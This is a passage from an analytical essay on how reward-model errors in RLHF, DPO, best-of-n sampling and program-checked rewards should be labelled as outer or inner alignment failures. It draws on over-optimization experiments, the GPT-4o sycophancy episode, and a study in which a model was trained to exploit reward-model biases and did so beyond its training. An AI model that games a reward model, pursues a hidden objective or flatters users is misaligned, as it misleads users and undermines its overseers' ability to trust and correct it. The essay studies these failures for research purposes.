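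This failure is hard to label. The policy learned the wrong ranking from correct comparisons, which suggests an inner failure. But no setting of θ gives a lower DPO loss. If the base objective is that loss, including the developers' choice of how often to compare each pair, the policy did what training selected for and the failure is outer.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to training to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. The model's overall accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Ordinary DPO evidently learned much less from the preference data than it could have. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that either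 RLHF or DPO can perform better, depending on whether the reward models or the policies are too limited.

The most direct evidence on generalization comes from Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained explicit reward models, which output a score, and implicit ones of the DPO kind, using the same data, loss and six starting models. They then measured how often each kind ranked two answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%:

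| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

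The explicit models performed much better on new wording, but the implicit models trained on chat did better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues attribute the gap on new wording to how each score is computed. An explicit model uses its internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to capture meaning. An implicit model adds up the probabilities of individual tokens, so training it to prefer an answer can lower its score for a paraphrase of that answer. In a small controlled test, they trained both kinds to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. On paraphrased answers, the explicit models were always right and the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

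Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as judge them. The task was to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models judged 99.3% of new cases correctly, slightly more than the explicit models, but produced no correct routes. Learning to judge therefore did not require learning to write, which counts against this explanation of the accuracy gap between reward models. They note that the result leaves open whether the gap between policies, which Swamy and colleagues were trying to explain, arises because judging answers is easier than writing them.

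At the ideal optimum, the same mistaken preference for padding can appear in a reward model or in a DPO policy, so using DPO changes only the error's location and label. These results show that, with real networks, switching methods also changes which mistakes the networks make. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that training can push both reward models and direct objectives beyond what the preference data cover, so neither method avoids this risk.

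### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n drafts for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the draft with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) calls it perhaps the most widely used way of aligning a model's answers without further training. The policy's parameters don't change, but the reward model has to run for every prompt.

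Suppose the drafts come from the reference model in the three-answer example, and the reward model has learned the length rule. It selects C whenever at least one draft is C, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Drafts (n) | C chosen | Mean learned score | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 7.8% | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| 16 | 27.6% | 2.55 | 1.45 |
| 64 | 72.6% | 3.45 | 0.55 |

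A few drafts help because they make it likely that at least one is B. The true score peaks at 1.75 with five drafts. With 36 or more drafts, users would be better off with a single draft and no reward model.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose and then fell as the number of drafts increased. The usual suspected cause of the fall is that a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer unlike those the reward model learned from. The resemblance to RLHF has a mathematical basis, since *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites proofs that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL constraint.

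However, this policy was never trained on the reward model's scores. It writes C in 2% of its drafts whether n is 4 or 64. If the system is the policy alone, scores from outside the system cause the extra padding. Researchers usually describe the reward model as a proxy that the selection process over-optimizes, which treats the reward model as the objective and makes this an outer alignment failure.

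The deployed product includes both models, though, and the scorer chooses every answer the user sees, so it is hard to describe the scorer as only a part of training. With the boundary around the product, the objective is to satisfy human judgements. Those judgements were right, so the error is inner in the looser usage. This description seems better here, and it agrees with how Hubinger and colleagues treated a learned predictor that guides a hand-written search. Anyone testing the product for safety would have to test the policy and the scorer together, because neither alone determines what users receive.

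Researchers in this literature use the terms loosely. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists "misspecification" and "goal misgeneralization" as two other names under which reward hacking has been studied, which makes an "outer" term and an "inner" term nearly synonymous there.

Developers can also fine-tune a policy to imitate the winning drafts and then remove the reward model from the product. If the imitation is perfect and n is 64, the new policy writes C 72.6% of the time. The failure is now outer when the boundary is drawn around the policy, because the policy's training examples were bad, although the reward model's score for C was 4 throughout.

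### One network as writer and judge

A DPO policy can score its own outputs. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that developers can use the implicit reward as an independent reward function after training. Swamy and colleagues had a DPO model filter its own samples this way. The selected summaries were better, although a separate reward model was significantly better at ranking them. Developers can also ask a language model whether an answer is good and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about explicit reward models also held for language models used this way.

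The risk is that the policy makes the same mistake when it writes drafts and when it judges them. The DPO policy that learned the length rule writes C 21% of the time. If it writes four drafts and picks the one with the highest implicit reward, the user gets C 61% of the time.

When one network both writes and judges, people generally draw the boundary between these two uses, treating the model as a policy when it writes and as a reward source when it judges. If its judgements are then used to train it, a wrong judgement is an outer failure for the policy. If the boundary goes around the whole network, the same judgement is an error inside the system, and the failure is inner. If the judge is a frozen copy, the situation is much like ordinary RLHF. But if the judge keeps learning along with the policy, each update also changes the objective, and one has to specify which version of the objective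 the policy is supposed to match. This problem arises whether or not the judge counts as an agent.

### The actor and the critic

PPO also normally trains two networks, the policy (called the actor) and a critic that estimates future reward. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that RLHF uses the reward model to train both. A mistaken score can therefore affect the policy directly or through the critic.

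The critic can also be wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the CoinRun actor ran through the wall that its critic valued most, although the reward was correct. The researchers call the actor's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They also warn that a mismatch between actor and critic could cause failures even if the critic had learned the true values.

Most people would treat the actor and critic as one agent and call both errors inner. If the boundary were drawn around the actor alone, the critic's error of assigning high value to the wall would be in the training signal, and so outer, while the actor's failure to stop there would be inner. Few people draw that boundary, and a good reason not to is that PPO also uses the actual reward, so the CoinRun actor was still rewarded for reaching the coin. Labelers don't correct an RLHF policy in this way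 while it trains on a fixed reward model. A reward model is therefore a better candidate for "the objective" than a critic, even though both are learned networks that output numbers.

Some methods, such as GRPO, have no critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes GRPO as comparing several answers to the same prompt with one another. Removing the critic also removes the boundary between actor and critic, but something must still score the answers.

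### Rewards computed by a program

For some tasks, a program can supply those scores by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero using rules and no neural reward model. Its researchers had found that neural reward models may lead to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them would have needed more computation.

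When a program checks the policy's answers, the usual boundary is easy to draw, with the policy inside and the checker outside. If the checker's tests accept faulty code, the reward is wrong and the failure is outer. If the tests are right but the policy behaves badly on new problems, the failure is inner. Reward model misgeneralization can't happen because there is no learned reward model. It could return if developers used a language model to write the tests or to judge answers that the program can't check.

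A policy can still misgeneralize when no part of the reward is learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained an agent with such a reward to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time. If the designers wanted it to find lines, it had learned the wrong goal.

In a more recent example, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) studied a language model that could follow either of two policies, named Alice and Bob. Reinforcement learning on one set of questions improved accuracy on that set but reduced it to 0% on another, although the underlying questions in both sets were identical. The model had switched almost entirely to the Bob policy. The paper concludes that training changed which policy the model selected, and that the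 model kept its ability to answer.

### Do the labels reflect practical differences?

Someone might object that the label ought to change with the method, because the methods differ in how developers can find and repair an error. If a separate reward model overrates padding, developers can discover this by having it score a few padded answers before they train any policy. With DPO, they have no finished scorer to inspect until they have trained the policy.

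Computing a DPO policy's implicit reward also requires the reference model. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models under realistic disturbances, uses the policy's probabilities alone when the reference model is unavailable. In the three-answer example, this would hide the length rule the policy learned. The policy scores C two points above B when we include the reference model, but 1.2 points below B when we leave it out, because the policy still produces C less often than B. DPO's implicit reward is easier to inspect in one way, since it is a sum over tokens and developers can see which words raised the score, whereas a plain reward model gives only a total.

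The repair also depends on the training method. With best-of-n, developers can cut the number of drafts from 64 to 4 without any retraining, which lowers the share of padded answers in the example from 72.6% to 7.8%. They can also change how the product selects a draft. *From Curiosity to Caution* made the selection more pessimistic, and accuracy then kept improving as n grew. With RLHF or DPO, developers would have to retrain the policy, and with RLHF they would first have to correct the reward model.

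The objection is partly right, because an engineer can tell which component to examine when an RLHF error is called "outer" and a DPO error "inner". But the labels are a poor guide to the repair. RLHF and best-of-n can use the same reward model with the same wrong score, and many people would call both failures outer, yet RLHF needs a new training run and best-of-n may need only a smaller n. RLHF and DPO errors can have opposite labels, but the obvious thing to try in both cases is to have labelers compare padded answers with good ones. In the three-answer example with β = 1, enough of those comparisons would bring C down to 0.5% under either method, if the networks could represent the correct scores. If they can't, Gopalan and colleagues' example suggests that DPO developers also need to watch how often they compare each pair.

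## Experiments that locate the error

Developers can find out which component to repair without agreeing on a label. They can replace one component, keep the others the same, and see whether the failure goes away. For example, if they suspect the reward model, they can replace its scores with scores they trust and retrain the policy from the same starting model, with the same prompts and training algorithm.

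### The substitution test

Tien and colleagues ran experiments of this form with robots, and the policies succeeded much more often when the true reward replaced the learned one. In the three-answer example, replacing the reward model's scores with the true ones lowers the probability of the padded answer C from 68.6% to less than 0.1% at β = 0.5.

This result is the same whether "the system" means the policy, the reward model or both. But the test requires parts that can be changed separately. DPO has no separate reward model to replace, so developers would have to change the comparisons or the training method. The test also requires a trusted reward, and choosing one means deciding what the intended objective is. If padding fooled the labelers, a reward that reproduced their judgement perfectly would not fix the failure.

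A successful swap doesn't show that the reward model was the only thing worth changing. In the example, the policy's mean true score depends on both the reward and β:

| Reward used in training | β = 2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1.35 | 0.62 |
| True | 1.45 | 1.96 |

Developers who start with the learned reward and β = 0.5 can more than double the true score by raising β, without changing the reward model. Correcting the reward instead more than triples the score. Strong optimization lowers the true score when the learned reward is used, but raises it when the true reward is used.

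For chat models, nobody has the true reward. If developers had it, they would have trained on it from the start.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by using a large reward model in place of human labelers. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized answers against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and measured how the gold score changed.

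The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy, and found that two simple formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

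Because the gold model supplied the labels and also defined the truth, there was no labeling error. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, so the optimizer was not failing either. In the regret identity, that leaves reward model error. This design excludes mistakes by real labelers, which Gao and colleagues name as the study's main limitation.

Gao and colleagues also considered what kind of reward model error made the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, so the gold score improves by less than the proxy score. If the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra proxy point adds half a gold point on average, so the gold score keeps rising on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike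 those in the proxy's training data. They illustrate this with a length rule much like the one in the three-answer example.

Experiments that changed one component at a time support this. Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, as did proxies trained on more data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold scores barely changed. The amount of over-optimization therefore seemed to depend much more on the reward model than on the policy. But they tried only two policy sizes, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model. That warning matters more for current models than for the GPT-3 models they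 tested.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements of the answers in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula still fit well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. So over-optimization can occur without a separate reward model, and an engineer can't tell from the curve's shape alone which component went wrong.

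*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study how the results depend on the number of comparisons, M, a relationship Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. The theory treats the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that has moved by a KL divergence of K can then gain at most σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the others. The best of N normal draws beats the average by at most σ√(2 log N), so the possible gain grows roughly as √(min{log M, K}).

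Aouad and colleagues tested this with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fit almost as well. Under either curve, the attainable gain grows slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the gain by only about 41% under the square-root rule.

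The theoretical limit applies however developers fit the reward model to the comparisons. A policy that reaches it needs more data, and training a different network on the same labels won't help. But the theory assumes independence, so it leaves out that real reward models can learn something about one answer from comparisons of others. The experiments also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences as future work.

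### A fresh policy for a finished reward model

The substitution test keeps the policy's training and changes the reward, but one can also do the opposite. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze a finished reward model and trained a randomly initialized policy on it. They wanted to check the common practice of judging a reward model by the policy that trained alongside it.

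McKinney and colleagues learned reward models for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from comparisons of the original policy's behavior. They varied that policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each. With longer training, the original policies got better but the new ones got worse.

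This is probably because a policy that trains for longer between rounds of comparison soon behaves well, so most comparisons are between good runs. The reward model learns to tell good running from slightly better running, but not how to guide an untrained policy. The original policy was already past the early stage of training, but a new policy has to start there.

Another experiment used a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies mostly stayed inside, so few comparisons covered behavior outside the room, and some reward models assigned very high scores to places outside. McKinney and colleagues call these "reward delusions". Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

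These errors resemble the score of 20 for answer D, which the policy never wrote in training. The original policy behaves well, so a substitution test has no failure to remove, but the reward model is still unsafe to reuse. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method with this flaw has really learned a policy, not a reward function, and that the reward model was a helpful part of the process. Such a method may be good enough if developers plan to deploy the policy and delete the reward model.

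A distorted reward model can also pass the test by luck. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a reward model in a simple grid world and found that it differed significantly from the true reward. Adding a second goal to the grid distorted the model's outputs, but the model still produced a good policy. With a different object in the grid, the same model would have led the agent to destroy the goal. Passing one retraining test is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model will behave in a different environment.

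### When a wrong score does no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why a reward model's errors and a policy's failures don't always match. They studied policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. A network computes each answer's probability from a raw number called a logit, and raising the logit makes the answer more likely. In the simplest case they analyze, where training on one answer doesn't directly change the logits of others, the logit of answer y grows at the rate

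π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

An answer's probability rises quickly only if the answer scores above average and the policy already writes it fairly often. Some reward model errors are therefore harmless. If the reward model gives a bad answer a score of −0.5 when it deserves −1, and the average is 0, training will still make the answer less likely. Errors on very rare answers also have little effect over a training run of limited length. Shang and colleagues prove that this holds even with exact gradients, where every answer contributes to the update, so failure to sample rare answers isn't the only cause.

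An error in the reward model can even speed up training. Suppose the best answer deserves a score of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8, and all others −1. The initial policy writes the mediocre answer 10% of the time and the best answer 0.1% of the time, so the average reward is about −0.82. With correct scores, the mediocre answer's logit initially grows about 89 times as fast as the best answer's. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost exclusively and can keep doing so for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy learns to write the best answer without first settling on the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this saves can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at first.

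This complicates the substitution test. If developers replaced that faulty reward model with the true reward, the policy could do worse within the same training time. They might conclude that the true reward was bad, even though every score was right and the policy was stuck. The result also depends on the initial policy, because one that already wrote the best answer often would have had no trouble learning from correct scores. Developers can guard against this mistake by repeating the test with different initial policies and longer training.

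Rewards computed by a program can cause the same problem. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to follow two instructions at once. In some runs it got half a point for each instruction it followed, and in others a point only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit sometimes led it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. Partial credit worked better in some exceptions.

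They also trained each of four language models with 13 different reward models, using a separate reward model as the ground truth. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model's quality, is how often it ranks the better answer first. It only weakly predicted which reward model would improve a policy the most. Shang and colleagues got somewhat better predictions from a version that ignores mistakes on answers scoring below the policy's average, but its rank correlation with the improvement was still below 0.4, and in some settings correlations were negative. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with equal test losses are equally robust to optimization. Their reward models all had the same design and source of labels, which may be why the loss was more informative in their experiments.

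An engineer can still ask whether a given reward model caused a given policy to fail. But the answer applies only to that reward model when used with that initial policy and algorithm. Even when the reward model's scores are wrong, they may not be the only cause of the failure.

### Policies that aim at the reward model

The policies described so far learned habits that happened to score well. A policy could instead learn to work out what reward models score highly and produce it. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, for which they deliberately trained such a policy. They invented 52 reward model biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model on made-up documents that described the biases as real. Then they trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held back the other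 five. The finished model exploited the held-back biases too, even though training had never rewarded it for doing so.

Training rewarded the model for exploiting the 47 biases, so that behavior came from a bad reward. The model exploited the other five by combining what it had read about reward models with a general aim of pleasing them. Correcting only the scores for those five would have changed nothing, because the model never received those scores. Replacing the whole reward with a trusted one would probably have prevented both kinds of exploitation, since training would not have taught the model the general aim. Someone who treats the policy as the system could call the trained exploits an outer failure and the others an inner failure, in the looser usage, although one training run produced both.

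The researchers then asked four teams, who did not know how the model had been trained, to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal representations. The team that failed could only query the model. Observing odd behavior is much easier than finding the aim behind it. We can't infer from this study how often ordinary RLHF produces a policy like this, because the biases were fictional and the researchers deliberately taught the model about them.

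The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic was a failure, but its cause is less clear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

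The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen even if each signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 and a flattering answer 0, while user ratings do the reverse. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.7 to 0.3. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.6 to 0.4.

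Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually, so replacing one part at a time might not have revealed the problem. Testing every combination of just three changes takes eight training runs. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, and users who tried the model liked it, though some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. No evaluation before release specifically measured sycophancy.

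Restoring the old model removed the behavior, which shows that something in the update caused it, but not which part, because the rollback reversed all the changes at once. OpenAI calls its own explanation an early assessment. If users did reward flattery, their ratings favored the wrong answers, and that part of the failure is a labeling error under any of the three boundaries. The developers chose the weights. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o was trying to please a reward model as such, as Anthropic's model was, and agreeable answers may simply have scored well.

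### Do repairs follow the label or the component?

Developers often respond to a failure by both correcting the reward and changing how the policy learns, or by doing neither. If they chose repairs by label, they would correct the reward after an outer failure and change how the policy learns after an inner one.

The easiest repair for a faulty reward model is a stronger KL penalty, which changes the policy's training but doesn't correct the reward model's wrong scores. Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping early. For a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty, so the penalty limited the damage without raising the best score the policy could reach. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Aouad and colleagues' results suggest increasing the distance the policy may move only in proportion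 to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same reasoning applies to DPO, where over-optimization also grows with distance, even though the failure often gets the opposite label.

Averaging several reward models is a way to repair the reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a learned reward is close to the true one on the base model's answers, a policy trained on it will also do well on the true reward, and uses this to explain why averaging helps. Averaging helps most when the models make different mistakes. Suppose three reward models all score A at 0 and B at 2. Two have learned the length rule and score C at 4, while the third correctly scores it at 0. Their average for C is 2.67, and the policy with β = 0.5 writes C 13% of the time instead of 69%. Using the lowest of the three scores reduces this to less than 0.1%. If all three models have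 learned the length rule, neither method lowers C's score.

Experiments have found both outcomes. In McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, averaging five reward models eliminated the retraining failures. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier results in which reward models with separately pretrained base models were more robust than those that differed only in fine-tuning, although they all shared some failures. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) similarly warns that all members of an ensemble may make consistent errors on unfamiliar answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several language models as judges of school mathematics answers. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, but late in training it still kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy had evidently found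 answers that all the judges scored highly.

New labels on the policy's own answers directly address such common errors, and they also work for hand-written rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with faulty hand-written reward functions, which are outer failures by any definition. One rewarded self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic, and they learned to block an on-ramp so that other vehicles couldn't join the highway. The method collects preferences between the current policy's behavior and a reference policy's, learns a correction from them, adds it to the original reward and repeats. It mostly lowers rewards that were too high and is meant to leave correct ones unchanged.

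Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on traffic control, pandemic rules, insulin dosing and a small grid world, using simulated preferences. After the first round of preferences, no rival method significantly outperformed it in any of the four. It also beat training on the faulty reward with a constraint to stay near the reference policy. That constraint is less useful when the reference policy isn't very good. The researchers then trained new policies on the repaired rewards. These policies learned reliably, but in the insulin task, much longer training eventually made performance worse.

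*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measures the effect of repeated rounds of fresh labels on learned reward models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model scored the answers of a 410-million-parameter policy, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the gold model labeled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new proxy and then a new policy. After one round, the gold score fell below zero when the policy moved far from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed positive. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Averaging the proxies from different rounds added little, though ensembles did better with the larger proxies.

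Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had predicted such diminishing returns. Under their simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

Wolf and colleagues also compared restarting the policy in each round with continuing from the previous round's policy. Restarting was more reliable. When they continued from a policy that had already over-optimized, its average gold score did not get above zero in the third or fourth round, even though it was training on newer reward models. The original error was in the reward model, but the policy had already learned from it, and repairing the reward model was no longer enough.

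## What the dependence implies for the outer and inner decomposition

If the label for a reward model error depends on the boundary, one might want to abandon the labels. The argument would go:

1. The label for a reward model error changes with the system boundary.
2. No boundary is privileged over the others.
3. Therefore, dividing alignment into an outer and an inner part is useless.

Moving the system boundary changes whether an error counts as inner or outer, but only for errors that arise between the preference data and the policy. These include the over-optimization that RLHF developers worry about most.

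No boundary is privileged in the sense that nothing in a training run picks one out. Gradient descent makes the same updates whatever anyone calls the system. But people draw boundaries for a purpose, and some boundaries suit that purpose better than others. Abel and colleagues accept a similar point about the reference frames used to judge agency. For example, a safety test of a best-of-n product has to include the reward model, while an engineer who can't change a finished reward model has good reason to leave it outside the boundary.

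Even if every boundary were equally good, the inner and outer labels could still be useful to people who draw the same boundary. Reinforcement learning theory has a similar problem with a different boundary, and theorists haven't abandoned the theory.

### A precedent in reinforcement learning theory

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) starts from programs that learn to play Atari games. Developers usually shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network. One can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent, and the program behaves identically either way. But the choice changes the optimal value function, Q*, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from an action in a given state if it acts as well as possible afterwards. Q* can give different values to two screens that look the same once shrunk if the states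 are full screens, but not if the states are the shrunken screens.

Some theoretical guarantees also change, as a small example shows. A learner is in context A or context B with equal probability. Its only available action earns a reward of 1 in context A and 0 in context B. The learner has only one function for predicting rewards, and it predicts 0.5 in both contexts. If a preprocessing step merges the two contexts and we count that step as part of the environment, the problem has one context. The action then earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the function still predicts 0.5. The learner can't distinguish between these two problems.

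A standard guarantee says that the learned policy's expected reward is at least

v* − 2√( C(ε + ε_approx) )

Here v* is the best achievable expected reward, and ε is how far the learned function's loss exceeds the lowest loss available. C measures how well the data cover the possible actions, and equals 1 here because there is only one. The last quantity, ε_approx, is the mean squared gap between the true expected rewards and the closest function that the learner has. With ε = 0, the guarantee depends on how we describe the problem:

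| | Two contexts | One context |
|---|---|---|
| True expected reward | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Learner's prediction | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ε_approx | 0.25 | 0 |
| Standard guarantee | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jiang's guarantee | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward the policy actually earns | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A guarantee of −0.5 is worthless, since rewards in this problem are never negative. Jiang gets the better figure under both descriptions by asking for less. The standard analysis penalizes a function for being wrong about individual states, even if the learner can't tell those states apart. Jiang requires a function f* that is right on average over the data that any candidate policy would produce. Any other available function must also have a squared loss that exceeds that of f* by exactly the mean squared difference between the two. If the data also cover the candidate policies well enough, the learned policy's expected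 reward is at least

v(f*) − 2√(Cε)

where v(f*) is the expected reward of the policy that follows f*. Jiang proves that, when these assumptions hold, this guarantee is always at least as tight as the standard one if ε ≤ ε_approx/2. He extends the approach to fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that learns multi-step behavior from a fixed dataset. His rule of thumb, which he admits is not perfectly rigorous, is that an analysis won't depend on the boundary if it refers to states only through the learner's own functions, averaged over naturally occurring data.

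Some boundaries are more useful than others, even though none is uniquely correct. The same paper gives an example of one that is legitimate but unhelpful. We can describe any reinforcement learning problem as deterministic by moving all its future random draws into a hidden starting state. Algorithms for deterministic problems avoid many difficulties and seem to apply to this description, but they would estimate the values for an agent that knows every random outcome in advance, and a real learner doesn't have that information.

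This precedent counts against the claim that boundary dependence makes a concept useless. Jiang explicitly doesn't call for abandoning boundary-dependent analyses, which make stronger assumptions and are easier to work with mathematically. The precedent is weaker support for keeping the words "outer" and "inner", because Jiang's own analysis replaces the classical value functions with weaker conditions. The equivalent for RLHF would be to look for quantities that stay the same when the boundary moves, and to use those when the boundary is in dispute.

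### What survives with one boundary

If everyone draws the same boundary and it includes the policy, solving the outer and inner problems closes the whole gap. When the boundary contains only the policy, the regret equals the error in the objective plus the policy's shortfall, so if neither exceeds 0.1 points, the regret can't exceed 0.2. The same holds when the boundary contains both the reward model and the policy, with the labeling error in the objective and everything else in the system. It doesn't hold when the boundary contains only the reward model, because the policy's shortfall is then part of neither problem. Solving both problems produces a good reward model, but someone still has to train a good policy on it.

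Developers also have to measure the error in the objective on the trained policy's answers. In the three-answer example, the error is negligible on the reference model's answers and becomes large only after the policy learns to pad its answers. A team that checked the objective only before training would think the outer problem was nearly solved.

Solving both outer and inner alignment is sufficient for building a good system but not necessary. With β = 2, the policy in the example improved on the reference model despite the wrong score for padding, because it didn't optimize that score very hard. This is a reason to treat the decomposition as one possible plan. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, mostly uses the terms this way. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard* (Turner, 2022) quotes an interview in which he describes a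 two-step strategy of developing an objective that captures what people want and then building a system that has internalized it. He doesn't think one can generally look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner.

### What fails when people mix boundaries

Suppose two laboratories each investigate 100 failures and find the same breakdown of causes: 30 come from bad labels, 50 from reward models that misgeneralized, and 20 from policies that misgeneralized. One laboratory draws the boundary around the policy alone and reports that 20% of its failures were inner. The other draws it around the policy and the reward model together and reports 70%. Pooling their results would give 45%, a figure that depends as much on where the laboratories drew the boundary as on how their models failed.

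Trends can mislead in the same way. If the laboratory that draws its boundary around the policy switched from RLHF to DPO, and its models went on making exactly the same mistakes, the 50 reward model errors would become policy errors. Its inner share would rise from 20% to 70% with no change in what users saw. (In practice, the mistakes would change somewhat too, since reward models and DPO policies generalize differently.)

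Published usage is too inconsistent for such counts to be reliable. MIT's *Week 3*, a session page from a fellows' course, describes inner alignment as the question of whether a model's actual goals match its training objective, "even when that objective is correct". The session also covers misaligned behavior that emerges from reward hacking. A faulty reward usually comes first in such cases, so someone who sorts failures by cause could call the start of the failure outer and only its spread inner. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* treats the two categories as two names for the same thing.

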